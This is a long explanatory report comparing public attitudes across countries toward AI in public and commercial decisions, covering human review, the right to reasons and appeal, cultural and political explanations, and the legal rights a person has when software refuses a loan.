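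For *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 987 people in Britain and 2,157 in Japan about government use of AI in November 2024. On a five-point scale, average support for AI performing simple routine tasks was 2.72 in Britain and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it fell to 2.23 in Britain and 2.75 in Japan. The fall was smaller in Japan, but both Japanese averages are close to the midpoint, which Japanese respondents tend to favour anyway.

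The Japanese public accepts AI more than the British public does, but both seem to value having a person involved. Pickering and colleagues cite a Japanese experiment in which people trusted the results of AI-assisted decisions more when they knew that humans were still involved. They also cite British surveys that found a strong preference for AI that advises while an official makes the final decision.

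There is no equivalent evidence from China on officials' control over individual decisions. The nearest is Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, in which Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI and preferred governments to firms as regulators. Wanting the state to control AI is different from wanting a human to review each decision, since a government could regulate AI strictly and still automate its benefits office. But the survey does show that people who put less weight on controlling AI themselves may want somebody else to control it. A company might reasonably cite Ge and colleagues when designing a more sociable assistant for Chinese users, but a government could not reasonably cite them to justify replacing its benefits officers with software.

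## Does everyone want reasons and a chance to appeal?

Most people probably want reasons and a chance to appeal, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments, Chinese and Mexican students, like American ones, responded better to a decision when they had a say in it. The effect was weaker among people who accept hierarchy, but this doesn't show that they have less need of appeals. The experiments also concerned human managers rather than AI. Few studies have compared countries on explanations of AI decisions, and almost none on appeals.

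### Having a say

Research on procedural justice examines how people react to the way a decision is made, rather than to its result. People respond better to decisions that favour them, but Brockner, Chen and colleagues note in *Culture and procedural fairness* that the result affects their reaction less when the procedure is fair. A borrower who is refused a loan should therefore resent it less if she had a chance to explain a gap in her employment.

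Psychologists call this chance to contribute "voice", and they have studied it more than any other part of fair procedure. People also judge a procedure fairer when whoever carries it out explains the decision and treats them with respect. Researchers have found effects of fair procedure in legal disputes, layoffs, pay cuts and workplace smoking bans. But most of this work took place in the United States, as Brockner, Ackerman and colleagues (2001) point out in *Culture and Procedural Justice*.

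They proposed that people object to having no say mainly when they think they are entitled to one. If so, people would mind less where power distance is high, because they expect their superiors to decide alone.

To test this, they asked business students to imagine working for a company that had just reorganised. Some were told that a new manager repeatedly consulted the staff before deciding, and others that the manager decided alone and then announced the result. One experiment compared 136 American and 118 Chinese students, and another compared 183 Americans and 114 Mexicans. The students rated how committed they would feel to the company and how much the manager tried to involve them.

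| Group (scale) | Commitment if not consulted | Commitment if consulted | Difference in commitment | Difference in perceived involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (1–5) | 2.63 | 3.57 | 0.94 | 2.46 |
| Chinese (1–5) | 3.27 | 3.60 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Americans (1–7) | 3.05 | 4.56 | 1.51 | 4.73 |
| Mexicans (1–7) | 3.80 | 4.81 | 1.01 | 2.63 |

Every group felt less committed when the manager did not consult them. The effect on Americans was nearly three times the effect on Chinese students and one and a half times the effect on Mexicans. The effect on Mexicans was still more than one standard deviation, which is large by usual standards. When the manager did consult the staff, commitment did not differ significantly between countries.

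Brockner and colleagues also studied real situations. They asked 244 German and 206 Hong Kong students about a recent dispute with another person. The correlation between having a say and being satisfied with how the dispute ended was 0.70 in Germany and 0.50 in Hong Kong. They then surveyed 253 employees of a pharmaceutical company in Guangzhou, in southern China. Among employees with low power distance, those who felt they had more say were more committed to the company (a correlation of 0.38) and more satisfied with their jobs (0.35). Among those with high power distance, the correlations were close to zero.

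The Guangzhou result is the best evidence that attitudes to hierarchy (power distance) matter, rather than nationality, because everyone worked for the same company. Power distance also accounted for the differences between countries in the Mexican and Hong Kong comparisons. When the researchers considered nationality and power distance together in the Chinese comparison, neither clearly changed the effect of voice. Across the four studies, these differences in reaction explained only 1 to 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

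In two studies from 1997, however, Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo found that having a say was as closely linked to judging that a dispute was handled fairly in high-power-distance cultures as in low ones. The findings may be compatible, because Lind and his colleagues measured perceptions of fairness, while Brockner and colleagues measured commitment and satisfaction. People everywhere might think it unfair to be ignored but differ in how much they turn against whoever ignored them.

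Some of the difference may also come from how much participants thought the manager involved staff. On the five-point scale, Americans rated the manager who consulted no one 1.60 for involving staff, while Chinese participants rated the same manager 2.90. Dividing the difference in commitment by the difference in perceived involvement gives a rough measure of how strongly each group reacted to the exclusion it perceived. The result is 0.38 for Americans and 0.50 for Chinese participants in one experiment, and 0.32 for Americans and 0.38 for Mexicans in the other. By this measure, the Chinese and Mexican participants reacted at least as strongly as the Americans.

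Brockner and colleagues reached a different answer by comparing people who perceived more involvement with those who perceived less. The link with commitment was still stronger among Americans, although the difference between Americans and Mexicans could have been due to chance. But they had not assigned those perceptions at random, so the link could appear even if involvement had no effect. For example, a person who thinks well of companies in general might rate both the manager and the company highly.

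### Minding less and wanting less

If these results carry over to AI, people in societies with high power distance will react less strongly when a bank lets software refuse them without a hearing. Fewer might switch banks or lose confidence in their bank. None of the four studies asked participants whether they wanted a say, so a weaker reaction doesn't show that these customers don't want an appeals process.

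People's reactions also depend on what they have come to expect. Brockner and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment in which researchers told some students that it was normal to have a say in how they were graded, and told others that it was not. Lacking a say bothered the first group more. Similarly, a borrower who has never heard of anyone appealing a bank's decision has no reason to feel cheated if she can't appeal, but she might well do so if the bank let her. Her reaction today is therefore a poor guide to how much she would value the right to appeal once she had it.

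The AlgoSoc survey is a more direct test. Support for a right to complain about AI systems was about equally strong in all six countries. If accepting hierarchy reduces demand for that right, support should have been much weaker in Brazil, which scores 69 on Hofstede's power distance index, than in Denmark, which scores 18. The survey may still have missed small differences.

People who accept hierarchy might also want a different kind of fairness. *Voice or Consistency* compares how power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) affects people's reactions to having a say and to being treated consistently, since those with high power distance tend to prefer strictly organised structures. A borrower who accepts hierarchy might not ask for a hearing but still want to know that the bank applied the same cut-off to everyone. An audit could show this, but an individual appeal usually could not.

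People who defer to a manager may or may not defer to software. They might defer to the bank that runs a scoring model as they would to its staff, or they might resent losing the human superior whose authority they accepted. The timing also differs, because the imaginary manager consulted people before deciding, while an appeal gives the borrower a say only after the bank has refused her.

### Wanting to appeal and not daring to

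Few appeals can also mean people are afraid to make them. *Contestability on the Margins* (2024) reports 44 interviews about refusals of housing assistance in the urban north-eastern United States and rural South India. The interviewees included applicants, staff who handled applications, and intermediaries such as lawyers and charity workers. No algorithms were involved in these decisions, but public bodies are developing them for the same purpose.

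In both places, applicants needed an explanation to challenge a refusal, but it was not enough. Some were afraid to challenge officials, and others lacked the legal knowledge to do so. In India, where the gap in power between applicants and officials was especially wide, officials might ignore the applicants. An agency that counted appeals would see few from these people and could easily assume, wrongly, that they were satisfied.

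These interviews also raise doubts about human review as a remedy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence than software. In their online study, the more people wanted control over their lives, the more they preferred human review. But some of the housing applicants could not speak in a way that officials found convincing. People value human review more if they expect the reviewer to listen, so a group's lack of interest in it may reflect the group's experience of officials rather than its values.

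### What multi-country studies of AI have tested

The broadest experiment on explanations covered 20 countries, including Japan, Nigeria, India and Brazil. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 1,921 people to 12 scenarios. Six had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as hiring, medical priority and court decisions. For some participants, the low-stakes scenarios included an extra sentence about how the algorithm worked, and for the rest, the high-stakes scenarios did.

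The extra sentence had no overall effect on trust. Leaving it out reduced trust only when the stakes were low and the participant knew a lot about statistics. But the sentence was a poor substitute for reasons. In one hiring scenario, it said the algorithm "uses clustering statistical techniques" and had shown high predictability, which would not tell a rejected applicant why they were rejected. Participants in that scenario also imagined being the employer using the software, not the applicant.

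The researchers did not test whether the explanation's effect differed between countries, so even a better explanation would not have shown whether some societies value reasons more. They recruited people through social media, and many of their samples, which ranged from 13 people in Türkiye to 326 in the United States, were too small for such a test.

A smaller experiment did find signs of a difference. *The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu, compared 297 people in Germany and South Korea and varied how much contextual information an AI chatbot gave them. South Korean participants trusted the chatbot more overall, and the effect of the added context depended on the country and the topic. But the chatbot only provided information on subjects such as health and migration, so participants had no decision to appeal against.

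There are large gaps in the research on decisions that affect people directly. No study appears to compare what kind of appeal people in several countries want when AI refuses them credit or removes something they posted online. On hiring, the 20-country experiment did not cover appeals, and the experiment by Wang and colleagues covered them but included only Americans. On welfare, the closest comparison is the set of housing interviews, which did not involve AI. Gadiraju and Bozzon, with colleagues at Delft University of Technology, interviewed 21 citizens about what they would need to contest a decision by a system that detects illegal holiday rentals, but studies of this size are too small for comparing societies.

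### Explanations designed for Western users

Most research on explainable AI, which tries to make AI decisions understandable, cannot fill these gaps because of whom it has studied. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, of how people responded to explanations of AI decisions. In 193 of them (94 per cent), the researchers showed no awareness that people from different cultures might respond differently.

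Only 107 of the 206 studies reported where participants came from. Of these, 87 sampled only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12 per cent of the world's population. Eleven sampled a mix, and nine sampled only people from elsewhere. Because the other 99 studies gave no location, the share with purely Western samples could be anywhere from 42 to 90 per cent. Of the 87 Western-only studies, 63 drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general.

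Peters and Carman doubt that people everywhere want the same kind of explanation. If they don't, findings from a Western sample may not apply elsewhere. Peters and Carman cite psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain behaviour by internal factors, such as character or beliefs, while people in India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China put more weight on circumstances, such as social roles or economic hardship. For example, one person might explain a bank robbery by the robber's greed, and another by his poverty.

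Explanations of AI can differ in a similar way. A bank could tell a refused borrower that its model put her chance of repaying at 81 per cent, mainly because she had changed jobs recently. This is an internal explanation, because it describes how the model works. An external explanation might be that the bank requires 85 per cent from every applicant for this type of loan, and that it raised the figure after losses last year. In the review, 183 studies tested internal explanations, and only seven considered explanations based on factors such as social rules or context. None of the studies compared people's reactions to the two kinds.

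Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has shown that cultures differ in which of these they want from AI, and that dividing the world into individualist and collectivist cultures risks stereotyping people. How people explain a robber's behaviour is weak evidence of how they want a credit score explained. Some Western people also want external explanations. One of the European experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues wanted an explanation to include who was in charge and whom to contact. In some of the research that Peters and Carman cite, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, which counts against the idea that people in more hierarchical societies are content with fewer reasons.

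The two kinds of explanation also support different complaints. With an internal explanation, the borrower can point out that she has been in the same job for six years. An external one gives her the cut-off, which she and other borrowers could challenge as too strict. If a bank provides only internal explanations, borrowers can dispute one decision more easily than the policy behind it.

Work since the review has only partly answered its criticism. The 20-country experiment has a far wider sample, and the German–Korean one tests whether explanations work differently in the two countries. In March 2026 the Worldwide Universities Network (2026) described plans to test in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America whether a version of ChatGPT that explains its answers helps people judge how far to trust them. This would improve on single-country studies, but it concerns chatbot users rather than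 people affected by a decision. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, still relied on participants in the United States, though it warns that people elsewhere may respond differently.

### Different ways to challenge a decision

Even a well-designed survey could miss people who want to challenge AI decisions if it asked about only one way of doing so. Someone who is refused a loan, for example, has at least four ways to challenge the decision.

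| Form of appeal | What the borrower does | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint | Asks for a review of her own case | The bank, or an ombudsman or court if she takes it further |
| Mediation | Asks a neutral person to help her and the bank reach an agreement | The borrower and the bank |
| Petition to an authority | Asks an official or regulator to step in | The authority, which may choose to do nothing |
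| Collective action | Joins other borrowers, or an association that represents them | The bank under pressure, a regulator or a court |

How people prefer to challenge a decision probably depends partly on what they are used to. China, for example, has "letters and visits" offices that receive petitions from the public. Suppose that 70 per cent of people in one country would file a complaint and another 5 per cent would rather petition an official, while in a second country the figures are 40 and 35 per cent. A poll only about complaints would show a gap of 30 points, although 75 per cent of people in each country want some way to challenge the decision.

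AlgoSoc's question about users' right to complain suits people who would write to the bank themselves, but it doesn't measure whether they would prefer somebody else to act for them. In the housing interviews, applicants often managed to challenge refusals only because intermediaries helped them prepare their case and pressed officials to respond. In rural India, charity workers went from door to door, while many American applicants did not know whom to call. An Indian applicant who would never appeal alone might gladly do so with a charity worker's help, but her answer to a question about appealing alone would suggest that she was uninterested.

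People may also want to challenge different things. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, notes that it is often unclear whether a person can contest the data behind a decision, the way the algorithm reached it, or the use of an algorithm at all. An individual complaint suits an error in a borrower's file. Collective action is better suited to challenging whether a bank should score people by machine, since a new decision in one case would leave the system in place. One expert interviewed by Schmude and colleagues described collective contestation as "translating personal issues into general matters and public fights".

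Some people would rather avoid needing to appeal. In the housing study, American applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before officials could refuse them over a criminal record, and officials in India could consider applicants for another plot of land if the one they wanted was unavailable. Similarly, a bank could ask a borrower for more information when her score falls just below the cut-off. This would give her a say before the decision, which the experiments on voice tested.

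To compare countries fairly, a pollster could describe the refused loan and ask whether people would want to challenge the refusal, who should hear the challenge, and whether they would rather act alone, through a representative or with others. The pollster could tell half the respondents that a challenge would be free and that the bank could not hold it against them. If many more people in that half wanted to challenge the refusal, cost or fear would explain part of the apparent lack of demand.

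## What accounts for the differences between countries?

Expected benefits and trust in government are the best available explanations for why people in some countries accept AI more readily than people in others. Cultural values may also contribute, but few researchers have tested them against these two explanations. Demand for safeguards differs less between countries, and no explanation yet accounts for those differences well. Most researchers have tried to explain acceptance instead.

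Five explanations compete, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Why it might matter | Prediction for acceptance | Prediction for demand for safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values | People who put the group before the individual may mind less if machines watch or judge them | Higher in collectivist countries | Lower for individual rights, such as appeals |
| Income and expected benefit | AI has more to offer where doctors, teachers and loans are scarce | Higher in poorer countries | Lower for rules that could delay AI |
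| Trust in one's own government | People expect officials to deal with any harm | Higher where people trust the government | Lower if trust replaces safeguards, higher if people think regulators do a good job |
| Political system | People get used to decisions that nobody explains | Higher in less democratic countries | Lower, especially for explanation |
| Exposure to AI | People learn what AI can do, and how it fails | Could go either way | Could go either way |

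The explanations are hard to separate because rich countries are more often democratic and individualist than poor ones, and their people have heard more about AI.

### Income and expected benefit

In the Melbourne survey, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. This may be because people in poorer countries have more to gain. A medical chatbot is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor than to someone with a clinic nearby. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar explanation. Half of its respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38 per cent in advanced economies.

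Newer data also show a divide by national income. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries. Roughly seven in ten adults or more in Australia, South Korea and the United States expect AI to cause job losses over the next two decades (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). People in richer countries were also generally more worried that AI would widen economic inequality.

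But income alone is a poor predictor of a country's attitudes to AI. Gillespie and colleagues list Israel, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland and Latvia as advanced economies where trust and acceptance are comparatively high. The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutes, surveyed about 42,000 adults in 29 countries on particular uses of AI. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that people in the Philippines were the most worried about losing jobs to AI, at 82 per cent, and the least comfortable with driverless cars and robotic surgery. People in the far richer Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with both technologies.

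Expected benefit fits these exceptions better than income does. Japan and South Korea have ageing populations and may need robots more than the Philippines, which has many young workers. But people who already like AI will also tend to say it brings benefits, so their answers can't show whether expecting benefits makes people like AI or liking AI makes them expect benefits. A better test would be whether an outside measure of need, such as the number of doctors per person, predicts acceptance of medical AI.

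Expecting benefits from AI seems to affect what people want regulation to achieve. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who saw AI as a risk preferred safety over innovation more strongly than others did. But optimism doesn't seem to eliminate support for safeguards, which is also high in countries that are enthusiastic about AI, such as Nigeria and Indonesia.

### Exposure to AI

The polling company Gallup is collecting much broader data on how people encounter AI. Gallup and Microsoft plan to cover more than 140 countries, and they published results from the first 37 in September 2026. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that makes sense in one country can confuse people in another where many have heard of AI but never used it.

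*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries, the exceptions being the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in the median country, 81 per cent of people knew that AI tools existed and 43 per cent used them daily. People who used AI more tended to trust it more and feel better about it. Yet the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry, a pattern that Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West".

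Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, said he did not know whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who already trust AI are more willing to use it. He also noted that Gallup had measured only whether people trust AI to give accurate information, not whether they think it is fair or safe.

"The West" also names a group of countries without explaining why people there are worried. The worried Western countries are rich, democratic and individualist, and any of these features could be the cause. People in Egypt and Palestine are worried too, and neither place is Western. Diego-Rosell suggests that people already under a lot of stress may carry it over into their feelings about AI, though we can't tell from the data how much of the worry is about AI itself.

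It isn't clear which countries have the most exposure to AI. In the Melbourne survey, more than 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI contrasts this with data on whole populations, which show AI use rising strongly with national income. The Melbourne panels in emerging economies were mostly educated and urban, so they probably overstate how many people there use AI.

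Moira Fagan, a researcher at Pew, links the fear of job losses in rich countries to awareness, because people there have heard more about AI and people who have heard more are likelier to expect job losses. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. In their published figures, countries with more awareness also had somewhat more people who were mainly concerned about AI, with a correlation of about 0.36 across the 25 countries.

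### Why country averages can mislead

Concern about AI tends to be higher in countries where people have heard more about it. But within many of the same countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited. In South Korea, 39 per cent of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. The pattern across countries therefore does not show that hearing about AI makes people worry.

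Inferring how individuals behave from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy, and income gives another example. People in poorer countries trust AI more, but Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more likely to trust it. Suppose that four-fifths of people in a poor country are low earners, and that 55 per cent of low earners and 65 per cent of high earners there trust AI. The national figure is 57 per cent. In a rich country, three-fifths of people might be high earners, with 35 per cent of low earners and 42 per cent of high earners trusting AI. The national figure is then 39 per cent, and these two national figures match the averages in the Melbourne survey. Higher earners trust AI more in both countries, yet overall trust is lower in the richer country, so something other than personal income must explain the difference between them.

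National averages also don't show most of the disagreement, which is within countries. For the three questions that Bautista and colleagues analysed, only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in answers was between countries. As with values, national differences can still be substantial. If 60 per cent of people in the average country worry about jobs and 6 per cent of the variation is between countries, about 70 per cent will worry in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 49 per cent in a country one standard deviation below it. But even a perfect explanation of why countries differ would leave more than nine-tenths of the variation between people unexplained.

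Cultural explanations are particularly prone to this fallacy. If people in collectivist countries accept AI more on average, it doesn't follow that the collectivists among them are the ones who accept it. Young, ambitious individualists in those countries might be the keenest. Finding out would require a study that measures values and attitudes in the same people.

### Democracy and individualism

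Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) tested several of the explanations together. They took the national averages from the Melbourne survey for acceptance of AI, trust in it, and how trustworthy people think it is. They then compared these with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Their method, linear regression, fits an equation of this form to the 47 countries:

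*Y* = α + β*D* + γ₁*X*₁ + γ₂*X*₂ + … + ε

Here *Y* is a country's average acceptance, *D* is its democracy score, each *X* is another feature of the country, such as its income, and ε is the part of *Y* that the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β shows how much acceptance changes with the democracy score when the other features stay the same.

People in more democratic countries accepted AI less. Without any controls, a country one standard deviation higher on democracy was 0.70 standard deviations lower on acceptance. Kiss and Rosa-García then controlled for age, gender, education, income per head and "AI literacy" (how much people said they knew about AI, how well they thought they could use it and whether they had received training). These controls reduced the gap in acceptance to 0.24. The gap in perceived trustworthiness fell from 0.77 to 0.30, and the gap in trust fell from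 0.69 to 0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A country five points higher on the democracy index would score only 0.2 to 0.3 of a point lower on the survey's rating scales.

Democracy also accounted for part of the gap in acceptance between rich and emerging economies. Emerging economies scored 0.51 points higher, but only 0.34 points higher once the researchers controlled for democracy. The link between democracy and acceptance held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt, and also when they used democracy scores from 2017. Some researchers think AI itself weakens democracy, but recent AI could not have affected the 2017 scores.

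To see whether culture was the real cause, Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism that Michael Minkov and Anneli Kaasa built from the World Values Survey. The index covered 42 of the 47 countries. The table shows the change in acceptance and trust, in standard deviations, when either index rises by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks results that are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

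| Other controls | Acceptance: democracy | Acceptance: individualism | Trust: democracy | Trust: individualism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.57 | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.51 |
| Demographics and income | −0.37* | −0.25* | −0.29* | −0.46 |
| Demographics, income and AI literacy | −0.35 | 0.03* | −0.25* | −0.14* |

Kiss and Rosa-García conclude that their findings for acceptance and trustworthiness hold after accounting for culture, and the bottom row supports them on acceptance. But the rows above it offer more support for culture as an explanation than their conclusion suggests. Before they controlled for AI literacy, individualism predicted trust in AI at least as well as democracy did.

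The answer therefore depends on whether it is right to control for AI literacy, which is doubtful. People rated their own knowledge, and Indians gave themselves high ratings even though few had heard much about AI. High ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm or a habit of giving positive answers, either of which would also raise acceptance. If culture makes people more eager to learn about AI, controlling for literacy also removes a real effect of culture.

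A regression of this kind can't show that democracy causes scepticism. The full equation has 11 explanatory variables and only 47 countries, so a few unusual countries can change the results. It also leaves out trust in government, which may be what links democracy to scepticism. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a survey of eight European countries by Pham and colleagues, in which people in "flawed" democracies trusted government bodies more and had a more positive attitude to AI than people in full democracies. Because every figure is a national average, the regression also can't show whether the people within a country who value democracy most are the ones who distrust AI.

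Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque decisions get used to them and stop asking for explanations, but they tested only acceptance and trust, not demand for safeguards. Other studies mostly provide evidence against the idea. Of the seven countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, China had the highest average agreement that AI requires regulation, and in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, transparency influenced Chinese choices about as much as American ones. The low weight that Chinese participants gave to privacy fits the idea better. Political system may therefore help to explain why people accept AI, but there is little sign that living under an authoritarian government stops people from wanting it explained or regulated.

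### Traffic cameras

Researchers often attribute differences between countries to culture without testing that explanation. *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 601 people in China, Europe and the United States to rate three kinds of traffic surveillance. In the first, staff watch the footage. In the second, AI analyses the footage and officers act on the results. In the third, AI also identifies offenders and shows their faces and names on roadside screens. The table gives average acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7, adjusted for age and gender.

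| Type of surveillance | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff watch the footage | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.86 |
| AI analyses the footage | 5.04 | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| AI also shames offenders in public | 4.77 | 3.01 | 3.18 |

The researchers write that these results "resonate with cultural theory", because collectivist societies may see surveillance as a common good while individualist ones care more about privacy. They also suggest that Chinese people are more used to AI in daily life, and that Western stories about rebellious machines have made Westerners suspicious. They acknowledge that they examined none of these mechanisms, and they did not measure participants' values, experience of AI or trust in the authorities. They also recruited people through online platforms and personal contacts and did not record education, so the three groups may have differed in other ways.

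The study's own results make a general cultural explanation less likely. If collectivists minded surveillance less, Chinese participants should also have been more accepting of ordinary cameras, but the three regions agreed almost exactly on those. General trust in the state should also have affected views of ordinary cameras, because the authorities operate all three systems. The regions differed only when AI was involved, so the difference probably has more to do with what people think of AI. Chinese participants thought AI surveillance would work about as well as the ordinary kind, while Europeans and Americans thought it would work worse. This fits the expected-benefit explanation, though it could also result from exposure.

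Wang, Yang and colleagues also draw advice about safeguards from their findings about acceptance. They suggest that designers might emphasise efficiency in countries such as China, and transparency and accountability in Europe and the United States. But they measured how transparent people thought each system was, not how much they wanted transparency. Chinese participants rated AI surveillance as more transparent than Western participants did (5.07 compared with about 4.25). People who believe they already know who runs the cameras and what they record may still object strongly if the authorities stop telling them.

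### Trust in one's own government

In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 55 per cent of people in the median country trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with figures ranging from 22 per cent in Greece to 89 per cent in India. Stanford HAI reports an Ipsos survey from the same spring in which an average of 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31 per cent in the United States to 81 per cent in Singapore.

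The two surveys' overall figures are almost identical, but their figures for particular countries differ widely. In Argentina, 33 per cent of Pew's respondents expressed trust, compared with 61 per cent of Ipsos's. In Canada the figures were 64 and 40 per cent. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the correlation is only about 0.3. Pew asked about the "country" and Ipsos about the government, and people may well trust their courts and civil servants more than the politicians in office. Pew also interviewed people by telephone or face to face in most countries, while Ipsos mostly used online panels. Any theory that relies on ranking countries by trust should therefore be checked against both surveys.

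Pew's data support a link between trust and acceptance. In its published figures, countries where more people trusted their own country to regulate AI had fewer people who were mainly concerned about it (a correlation of about −0.5). Unlike the pattern for awareness, this one also appears within countries. In 19 of them, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51 per cent of people who were mainly excited had this trust, compared with 16 per cent of those who were mainly concerned.

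Trust also varies with politics, which makes it hard to treat as a fixed part of a culture. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted their country on AI more than other people did. In the United States in March 2025, under a Republican president, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners expressed trust, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The gap might well reverse under a Democratic president, even though Americans' basic values would hardly have changed.

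Trust in government is associated with acceptance of AI both between and within countries. Nobody has yet shown the same for collectivism or for living under an authoritarian government. The association doesn't prove that trust leads people to accept AI. Optimistic people may be confident about both government and AI, and people who like AI may assume that somebody has it under control.

### Does trust replace safeguards?

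If trust in government replaced safeguards, people who trust their government would see less need for checks on AI. India supports this idea most strongly, with the highest trust in Pew's survey and the lowest support for AI regulation in the Melbourne one. Pew's trust figures and Lundgren and Tallberg's averages on whether AI requires regulation have a correlation of about −0.7 across the six countries in both surveys. Without India, the correlation is about −0.2, which means very little with five countries. But Indians also gave the Melbourne survey's assurance measures unusually high scores, so their trust seems to reduce demand for new laws more than demand for checks in general.

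There is no clear sign that trust in government replaces the desire for disclosure. In Indonesia, 76 per cent of people trusted their government in the 2025 Ipsos survey, and 91 per cent supported disclosure in the 2026 round, the highest share of any country surveyed. Americans and Japanese had similarly low trust in their governments, at 31 and 32 per cent, but 82 per cent of Americans supported disclosure, compared with 68 per cent of Japanese. Either trust has little to do with wanting disclosure, or other influences hide its effect.

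Trust in AI, as opposed to trust in government, seems to depend partly on safeguards. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found that the strongest predictor of trust in AI was a combination of believing that safeguards are adequate and having confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. This suggests that many people trust AI because they think someone is checking it. If so, a government that removed the checks because people already trust AI could undermine that trust.

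The model is limited because the same people answered all the questions at the same time. Someone who likes AI may simply assume that the rules are adequate, and most respondents could not name a single rule. The predictor of trust is therefore people's belief in safeguards, which may be mistaken. People can be confident because their regulator is good or because they have never heard about its failures.

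The American evidence also suggests that distrust of government and demand for AI rules don't always go together. Americans had the lowest trust in their government in the Ipsos survey, and Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of them thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 27 per cent who thought it would go too far. But Bullock and colleagues found that, among individual Americans, those who trusted the government more were also more supportive of regulating AI. People who want a regulator may be frustrated with the one they have, while those who have given up on government may see no point in asking it for more.

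Comparing countries is unlikely to settle whether trust in the state makes people want fewer safeguards on AI, but elections could help. When a government changes, the outgoing government's supporters tend to lose trust in the state and its opponents tend to gain it, while their culture, income and laws stay much the same for some months. Researchers could ask the same people before and after an election whether they want the use of AI disclosed and its decisions explained and open to appeal. If trust does reduce the demand for safeguards, the losing side should begin to want more of them and the winning side fewer.

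## What do different legal systems give a person facing an automated decision?

As of December 2026, a person refused a loan by software has a legal right to reasons in the European Union, China, the United States, South Korea and Brazil. In Japan, she depends on her bank and its regulator's guidelines. Far fewer legal systems give her the right to have a person review her case. The laws also differ in who can make the bank comply, which may matter more to her than the right's wording. Public opinion explains little of the difference between these laws, because people who want similar things live under very different rules.

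The table shows what the woman whose bank refused her within a minute could expect in each place, assuming no employee took part in the decision.

| Place | Must the bank tell her that software decided? | Does it owe her reasons? | Can she have a person review the decision? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes, on request | Yes | Data protection authorities and courts |
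| China | In general terms | Yes, on request | She can reject the decision, but the next step is unclear | Cyberspace regulator, courts, prosecutors |
| United States (federal law) | No | Yes, the main ones | No | Regulators and private lawsuits |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes, under federal law, plus the software's role | Where "commercially reasonable" | State attorney general |
| Japan | No | No, though supervisors expect an explanation where possible | No | Financial supervisor, mainly through guidance |
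| South Korea | On request, and perhaps in advance | Yes, on request | No firm right, but she can ask for a new score | Financial and data protection regulators |
| Brazil | On request | Yes, apart from trade secrets | She can have a review, but not necessarily by a person | Data protection agency, consumer bodies, courts |

### European Union

The main European right, which predates the AI Act, is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 2018, it has given people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank can still automate a loan decision if this is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the borrower explicitly consents. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the borrower reach a human, give their view and contest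 the decision.

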